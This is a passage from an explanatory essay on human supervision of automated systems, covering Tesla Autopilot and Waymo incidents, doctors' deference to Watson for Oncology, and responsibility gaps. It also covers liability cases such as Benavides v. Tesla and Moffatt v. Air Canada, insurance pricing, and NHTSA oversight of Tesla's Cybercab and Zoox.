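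Drivers had full authority to take over, but Autopilot's controls discouraged them from sharing the steering. Autopilot resisted when they steered, and its steering switched off if they pushed harder. Competing systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it while the car continued to control its speed. Of these crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds later.

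A driver who can override the software can also cause a crash by doing so. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down and hit a family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. According to the news site Teslarati, the software update made visual alerts more prominent, made the automated steering easier to switch on and off, added checks on the driver, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 the update had reached 98.8 percent of the cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

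Installing the update is much easier than changing how people drive. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving updated cars and the agency's preliminary tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need an optional safeguard are the least likely to use it. However, 20 crashes among two million cars can't show whether drivers became more attentive, because the document doesn't include the miles they drove or a comparison with the months before.

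Investigators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla product that also requires constant supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact, so a driver relying on the warning would have had almost no time to respond.

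On March 18, 2026, NHTSA advanced this investigation to a stage that can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported Tesla's claim that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. The agency's document records only that the update "may have affected" three.

The expanded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). A separate investigation, begun in October 2025, covers 2.9 million vehicles and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on drivers who misuse both Tesla systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

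### The remote worker who answered "No"

Waymo's remote staff don't have to watch an uneventful road, because the car contacts them when it needs help. The car also waits for a reply, so they should usually have more time to respond than a driver in an emergency. This kind of supervision can still fail, as it did in the school bus incident in Austin on January 12, 2026.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo approached an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, more than 1,000 miles away, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB.

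The software had detected the possible danger and correctly stopped. The worker had the authority to answer but didn't know the right answer. Investigators haven't determined why. The video may have been unclear, the worker may have looked at the wrong moment, or there may have been too much pressure to answer quickly. Other vehicles were passing the bus, which might also have made it seem inactive.

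The form of the question made this mistake more dangerous, because a single "No" was enough to release the car. Suppose that the software is 80 percent confident that a bus's signals are active, and that workers answer wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

*(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98)*

or about 7.5 percent. If the software had started at 95 percent confidence, the chance would be 28 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why even an accurate worker's answer should not always outweigh what the car has detected. The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. A wrong "Yes" delays an empty car, while a wrong "No" could lead it to hit a child.

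Outsiders know little about how Waymo staffs this work. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include how long the reply took, how many cars the worker was handling or what the worker could see. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about companies' use of remote operators. The clearest evidence of delay is the backlog of requests during the San Francisco blackout. Hiring more people would shorten such queues, but in Austin the mistake happened even though a worker answered.

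A person supervising a car remotely may miss a problem even with a live camera view. NHTSA investigated two crashes involving Summon, a Tesla feature that lets an owner move an empty car with a phone app. Snow had partly or fully covered the front cameras, and the app showed the obstructed view. Neither user stopped the car before it hit a parked vehicle.

### Doctors who follow the software

Doctors have far more time to judge a treatment than drivers have to avoid a collision, and they have the authority to refuse the software's advice. The main uncertainty is whether they can tell when it is wrong. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, tested how Watson for Oncology affected doctors with different levels of expertise. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers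 each reviewed a selection from 88 breast cancer cases at a New Jersey hospital. For each case, they chose a treatment, looked at Watson's options and data on how similar patients had fared, and then chose again.

| Doctors | Chose a treatment Watson did not recommend, before seeing its advice | After seeing its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Other oncologists | 24.5% | 4.7% |

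The specialists changed 6.4 percent of their decisions and the other oncologists about 39 percent. McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson had improved the second group's choices. That is plausible, because this group had agreed with Watson less often than the specialists had, and Watson's advice brought them closer to the specialists' usual choices. But the study measured only agreement with Watson, which would also have risen if the doctors had followed wrong advice.

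In seven cases, at least two specialists disagreed with Watson. The specialists kept to their own choices when they saw its advice. These cases would have been the best test of whether less experienced doctors recognised doubtful advice or accepted it, but the paper doesn't report those doctors' choices in these cases separately.

The study also had no control group that reconsidered the cases without Watson, so some of the changes might have come simply from taking a second look. Several authors worked for IBM Watson Health or for Cota, the company that supplied the data on similar patients. One of them, Andrew Norden, had criticised Watson in internal slides two years earlier.

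Less experienced doctors had the most to gain from Watson but were the least able to catch its mistakes. Hospitals that used it to replace scarce specialists would have had few people who could recognise unacceptable treatments like those the Bangkok panel rejected.

Clinicians can also err by ignoring good advice. In the 2026 trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, clinical officers seldom followed the tool's warnings in full, although experts considered most of the warnings sound. The experts' criticism of the officers' decisions did not distinguish between good advice they ignored and any bad advice they accepted. To measure the two errors separately, researchers would have to give some clinicians deliberately wrong advice and compare them with colleagues who received correct advice or none.

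### Designs that help

Attention monitoring addresses complacency most directly. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driving seat looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. In Tempe, such a camera would probably have exposed the operator's habit within a few trips. But a camera can detect only where people are looking, and a driver watching the road may be thinking about something else. Too many alerts can also make matters worse. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

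Earlier warnings give people time to understand a situation before they have to act. They are practical when the software can predict trouble. Uber's system, for example, warned operators before the end of its approved route. They don't help when the software fails to detect its own problem, as in the Tesla crashes in poor visibility. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not be built.

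After the Tempe crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and let its own software brake to reduce the force of a collision. It also stopped discarding an object's earlier positions when the label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting the woman. The company knew which crash it had to prevent, so the result is weak evidence about other situations. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

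Asking people for their own judgement before they see the software's answer can make deference easier to detect, because it leaves a record of every change that a specialist could review. Even so, the less experienced oncologists in the Watson experiment, who recorded their own choices first, changed about 39 percent of their decisions after seeing the software's answer. Waymo could have two workers answer separately before a car passes a possible school bus. If each were wrong 2 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases. Real mistakes would coincide more often, because the same blurred video could mislead both workers.

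Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She suggested that operators practice regularly, either by running the equipment by hand for a short period each shift or by using a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get so little experience from real failures.

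People can add errors, but they also help keep systems safe by adapting. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists often treat differences in how people perform as a defect to remove or control, even though most of the specialists' own solutions would fail without people's ability to adapt. Waymo's software lacked this ability, which let the driver who had never seen a traffic break guess what the police wanted.

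Human supervision works best when people have time to think. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a student ran out between queuing cars into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The software braked, but the car still hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote worker in Novi then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

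## Who answers when the system causes harm

A drunk driver who hits someone causes the injury, deserves the blame, owes compensation and has to explain what happened. With automated systems, these responsibilities can fall on different people or on nobody. Causal responsibility means only that a person's act or a machine's behaviour helped bring about the harm. Moral blame means that others may fairly resent or criticise someone for it. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable by a court, to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Accountability is the duty to explain what went wrong and put it right.

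In ordinary life, too, one of the four can be present without another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning can cause a crash without deserving blame. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong. Waymo had to explain to NHTSA why its cars drove past school buses, although it reported no collisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes the four harder to sort out, because people still expect an account of what happened but have more trouble working out who caused it.

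### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines leave nobody to blame. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
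3. Some of the harm that such machines cause is therefore outside anyone's control.
4. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for that harm.

The first premise matches how people treat simpler products. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias illustrated the second premise with an imaginary lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could not have foreseen the wait. Matthias didn't think society would give up such machines, and he concluded that it would have to change its moral practice and its laws.

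The second premise fits today's driverless cars less well than it fits his lift. Waymo's software changes when the company sends out a new version, and Waymo built, tested and chose to release the version that introduced the school-bus fault. A weaker form of the premise does apply, because nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned. Engineers have to infer it from tests, which miss some things.

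But a company that can't control each action still controls whether to release the system, where to run it and when to withdraw it. Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote. He allowed that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but called that "a different point". He also dismissed statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform well doesn't guarantee that a given one will. This seems too quick, since a company can control whether it imposes a known risk. A drug company can't tell which patient will have a dangerous reaction, but if it knows that one in a thousand will and hides the figure, few people would excuse it.

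This reply still leaves some harm with nobody to blame. A company might test thoroughly, disclose what it found, watch its cars closely and still have a crash that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen. Matthias described an older version of this case, in which a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost. The responsibility gap therefore exists, but it is probably much narrower than he claimed, and part of it consists of ordinary accidents.

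The other main reply is that a court can order payment without blaming anyone. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the law has long separated them. In many places, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful. Lawmakers can do the same for software. Such a law would compensate victims, but it wouldn't give a family an explanation of why someone died.

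### The crumple zone and the operator in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments and automation had made it hard for the operators to understand what was happening.

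Within two weeks of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the company settled with members of the victim's family for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the safety operator for negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

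Elish's idea only partly fits this case. The operator would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road, so she had more control than the pilots and plant workers Elish described, and some blame was fair. It's harder to justify charging only her. She could have prevented crashes only on her own shifts, while Uber's decisions to remove other safeguards affected every car in the fleet.

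Criminal law partly explains the difference. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. That is far easier with a video of one person looking at a phone than with a series of decisions by many managers, each of whom could say someone else was handling the risk.

### Dividing the fault: *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can split responsibility by percentage, as one did in August 2025 in a case about Tesla's Autopilot. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

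The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) reports that McGee, the driver, told police he had looked down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. He knew he was responsible for stopping at signs. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash.

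Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had made this kind of carelessness likely. The owner's manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. According to the plaintiffs, General Motors already prevented its competing system from working outside its intended roads. Autopilot also responded weakly to drivers who ignored it. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which shut off the feature because he wasn't paying attention, but he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Before the crash, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

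The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

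The link between Autopilot and the crash was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts conceded that people use phones in every kind of car, that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, even if Tesla was not the only or main cause.

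Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver with the same 67 percent share of the fault would collect no damages for their own injuries, and that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. The verdict therefore helps bystanders much more than Tesla's customers.

The $243 million verdict against Tesla may not stand. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of all three states have asked that court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times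 the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million if the judges counted only Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, but would leave it unchanged if they counted the full $129 million. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that the appeal was still open on November 9, 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness.

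Tesla has settled most similar cases before a jury could hear them. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a highway, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. In terms of the four ideas, a settlement like this provides some liability, because it can compensate a family, but almost no accountability, because the public learns little about what went wrong.

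### A chatbot's promise

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involves a much smaller sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but got no refund.

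Moffatt complained to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information it gave was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless in giving it, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that doing so had cost Moffatt money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers accepted all five points and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

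Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

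The decision gives a simple answer to Matthias, at least for businesses that use a chatbot to speak to their customers. Rivers held Air Canada responsible because it had put the chatbot on its site and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He did not ask whether anyone at the company could have predicted the reply. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) regards the ruling as a small extension of earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program.

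*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, as Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* notes, and its decisions don't bind higher courts. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal made no findings specific to large language models. Moffatt was also a paying customer asking about the airline's own prices. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain would find it harder to show that the company owed them a duty of care, and the company would point to its warnings that the answers may be wrong.

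Misrepresentation claims do not help people who never received the information. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence firm's commentary, the judge dismissed such a claim before trial because Tesla did not owe Benavides and Angulo the kind of direct duty that Florida law requires. The couple were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said about Autopilot, although the driver might have.

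### The ticket with no driver

Traffic law usually punishes drivers, so it is hard to apply to a car without one. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, who suspected drunk driving, stopped a car that had made an illegal U-turn and found a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. The department said they could not issue a ticket because "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (The Independent, *Waymo now under federal investigation after reports self-driving taxis don’t stop*).

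It was clear which company was responsible for the car, but the California officers had no procedure for holding it accountable. During the same school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, was sending Waymo citations for passing its buses, so the problem was California's rules, not the technology.

California has partly fixed this. Since July 1, 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on how the department uses its power over permits. That power may matter more than a fine, since a few hundred dollars can change how one person drives but is trivial for Waymo. A record of repeated violations is more useful because it can reveal a fault that the whole fleet shares.

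### What an injured person must prove

If a driverless car misidentifies a cyclist, turns across her path and breaks her leg, her chances of compensation depend on what the law requires her to prove.

| Approach | Who pays | What the cyclist must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury |
| Product liability in Florida | The manufacturer | The car was defective when it left the manufacturer, and the defect caused her injury |
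| Product liability under the new EU directive | Usually the manufacturer | The same in principle, but a court can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases |
| British law on self-driving vehicles | The car's insurer first | The car was driving itself and caused the accident |

Negligence law suits human drivers, because most people can judge whether someone drove carelessly. It works badly when any carelessness would have happened in an engineering office a year before the crash. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car would have to find out what the company tested and what it knew. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, she would get no compensation, even if the software had plainly made a mistake.

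Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Florida, where the *Benavides* jury sat, has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product, used as intended or in a foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

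Both tests are hard to apply to driverless cars. Few consumers have clear expectations about how a car should identify cyclists. If they expect it to drive as well as a careful person, a car with an excellent overall record could still be defective because of one mistake that no careful person would make. The risk-utility test seems easier to apply to a fixed rule, such as Uber's one-second delay before braking, than to a neural network with millions of weights. A network trained on more pictures of cyclists might have recognised the cyclist in this case, but it might also have made a new mistake elsewhere. Florida also requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, which can cost more than the damages for a broken leg.

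The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 is meant to reduce these difficulties. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer stays liable for faults that arise from updates under its control. Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a maker can't avoid liability merely by arguing that the product changed itself.

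The directive leaves companies some defences. One applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. If a machine's error was unforeseeable, the defence could recreate part of Matthias's responsibility gap in law.

Britain has gone further with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answer to the government for how a vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for that driving, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The Act requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge on board. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or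 anyone else at fault. The cyclist would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, though the insurer could pay her less if she was partly to blame.

The British approach is the easiest for an injured person, but it covers only vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves. Driver assistance doesn't qualify, so after a crash like the one in Key Largo, the claim would start with the driver and his insurer. Much of the 2024 Act is also not yet in force, and the government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. Quick payment has a drawback too. If the insurer pays without a dispute, nobody has to establish in court why the car turned, so accountability depends on whether regulators investigate.

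### The doctor who follows the software

In most countries, a patient who sues a doctor over treatment that involved software such as Watson must prove negligence. The patient must show that the treatment fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. The software's advice may be part of the evidence, but it does not replace the doctor's judgement.

A doctor who followed Watson's suggestion to give bevacizumab to a bleeding patient would have had little defence, given the warning on the drug's label. Courts have similarly held lawyers responsible for filing cases that ChatGPT invented, because checking citations is a lawyer's job.

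Doctors may have a legal reason to reject unusual advice from software even when it is right. Suppose the software recommends a new treatment instead of the standard one. If the patient dies, a doctor who followed the advice has departed from normal practice and may be liable, while a doctor who ignored it has done what most colleagues would have done. The safest legal course is therefore to follow the software only when its advice matches standard care, which removes much of the reason for having it. This may change if following good software becomes part of standard care, because a doctor could then be negligent for ignoring it.

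Doctors can also be blamed for a system's mistakes. McNamara and colleagues found that less experienced oncologists often changed their choices after seeing Watson's advice, so it would be odd to treat the final decision as entirely theirs. Matthias raised a related problem with a program that detects lung cancer. A hospital could require an expert to check each result and take responsibility for it, but developers had designed the program for places with no such expert. A clinician who approves advice without the training to evaluate it is legally responsible for the decision but has very little control over it.

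A patient might also sue the hospital for buying or using the software badly, or sue the software's developer. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so a claim against the developer is uncertain. The EU directive counts software as a product, but the patient would still have to link the injury to the software rather than to the doctor who accepted its advice.

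### How insurers price driverless cars

Whoever is liable will usually want insurance, and an insurer has to estimate how many claims to expect before setting a price. Insurers have decades of data on millions of human drivers, whose habits change slowly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) explains why the usual methods fit driverless cars badly. A company may enter a city where it has no record, and each software update can suddenly change the risk.

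When a record is too short to trust by itself, insurers blend it with a wider average:

*estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate*

The credibility weight, Z, is between 0 and 1 and rises as the record grows. Jang calculated it for Waymo from 648 crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles, which is high because the reports include very minor bumps.

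| City | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's own crash rate is the worst, but it gets so little weight that the city's estimate is nearly the same as Los Angeles's. Giving it little weight was probably wise. Jang had to estimate each city's miles by dividing Waymo's totals according to each city's share up to December 2025. Waymo drove about as far in Austin in the next six months as in all the time before, so the true mileage there was probably higher than Jang's estimate and the crash rate lower.

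A new city has no local record to blend, so Jang trained a model to measure how similar cities are, using features such as their road layouts, populations and past fatal crashes. An insurer could then rely most on the closest match. The model matched Boston most closely with San Francisco, and Denver with Austin. The forecasts were still extremely uncertain. Miami's 95 percent range ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. A first million miles with no crashes would lower Miami's middle estimate from 0.68 to 0.30, and three crashes would raise it to 2.13.

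These forecasts aren't ready for setting prices. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are all below 1.2, far lower than the rate in any city where Waymo had a record. The model seems to have left out the effect of the software version that accounted for most of the crashes. In tests on cities that Jang held back, the similarity measure also did no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. He estimated that about twelve cities would be needed to show a reliable advantage over a simpler measure of similarity.

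Shared software also makes claims harder for insurers to predict. If 4,000 people insure their own cars, one driver's bad habit has almost no effect on the others' claims, so the total is fairly predictable. But a faulty update to a fleet of 4,000 cars can raise claims across all of them in the same week. An insurer would have to hold more money in reserve for the fleet than for the individual drivers, even if both averaged the same number of crashes.

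## What regulators require before release and learn afterwards

Regulators lack much of the data that insurers also want about driverless cars, but they still have to decide which cars may use the road. They have four main tools. Before release, they can require approval from an official body that examines the product, or accept self-certification, in which the company declares that its product meets the rules and the government may check later. After release, they can require companies to report accidents, and they can stop a service by suspending a permit or ordering a recall. American law applies these tools unevenly to cars and medical software.

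| Product | Approval before release | Required reports after release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car with ordinary controls | No federal approval, but permits in some states | Certain crashes | Federal recalls, suspension of state permits |
| Driverless car that doesn't meet federal equipment standards | Federal exemption, plus permits in some states | Certain crashes and whatever the exemption requires | The same, plus withdrawal of the exemption |
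| Medical software that legally counts as a device | Federal review for most products above the lowest risk class | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Federal recalls, court orders |
| Software for clinicians that meets the terms of a 2016 exemption | None | None | Officials must first end the exemption |
| General-purpose chatbot | None | None specific to medicine | Officials must first show that it is a medical device |

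### Self-certification and the Cybercab

Under a 1966 US law, a company may sell a car only if the car meets every applicable federal safety standard and the company has certified that it does. The company must not certify the car if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading in an important respect. NHTSA does not examine the car first.

These standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, and none tests how well software drives. Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026) explains that a fully driverless car therefore needs no approval from NHTSA if it keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Waymo adds its equipment to ordinary cars, so it has largely avoided the problem Tesla now faces.

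Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, and Tesla certified that it met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, although only 45 were registered in Texas at the time, according to the L.A. Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*.

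The brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to explain, because it states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" and the Cybercab doesn't have one. Another standard concerns turn signals that switch off when the driver turns the steering wheel back. On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, and NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) asks about two possible justifications. Tesla may have decided that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. Or it may have certified the cars with temporary controls attached and then removed them, in which case NHTSA asks how that complies with the legal ban on disabling required safety equipment.

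NHTSA's proposal to change the brake standard for cars without drivers weakens the first justification, since the change would be unnecessary if the standard already didn't apply to them. The justification still has some appeal, because a brake pedal protects nobody if there is no driver to press it. The agency had also written in 2022 that further changes would "likely be necessary" before a company without an exemption could sell a car that only software can drive. According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), the agency asks in the last of its 21 requests how selling the Cybercab is legal in light of that statement. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, doubted in Outlook Business that any reasonable interpretation could make the car compliant, and the courts may eventually have to decide whether it is.

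Tesla had to answer under oath. Falsifying or withholding information can lead to a fine or up to 15 years in prison, but the civil penalty for an incomplete answer is at most $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million, which a company would reach after more than 13 years of refusing to answer.

The public has learned almost nothing from Tesla's answers. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA extended the deadline from September 30 to October 30, and that Tesla then marked its whole response as confidential business information. NHTSA's chief counsel can grant Tesla's confidentiality request or require a public version, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. By early November, the agency had not said that the Cybercab violated any standard.

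Even a public answer would mostly show whether the car's equipment is legal. A separate NHTSA review concerns how the car drives. In September, someone petitioned the agency to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence supplied with the petition was three video links, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

### Zoox's exemption

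Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also makes a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but it asked for permission first, applying for an exemption in August 2025. NHTSA granted the exemption on July 30, 2026, on the legal ground that full compliance would keep Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met the standards.

The exemption releases Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The exemption lasts two years and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA can also issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as the technology improves. Zoox must provide detailed data on crashes, other safety incidents and how its software handles real traffic, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering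 Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026).

NHTSA learns much more about driving from these conditions than from a certificate, but they also give companies a reason not to ask for an exemption. A Tesla executive has said the 2,500-vehicle limit would not apply to the Cybercab. If Tesla's certification stands, the company will avoid both the cap and the extra reporting because it didn't ask for an exemption. Asking also doesn't guarantee an exemption. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, sought one for a shuttle called the Origin but never received it, according to Levin in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

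### New federal rules

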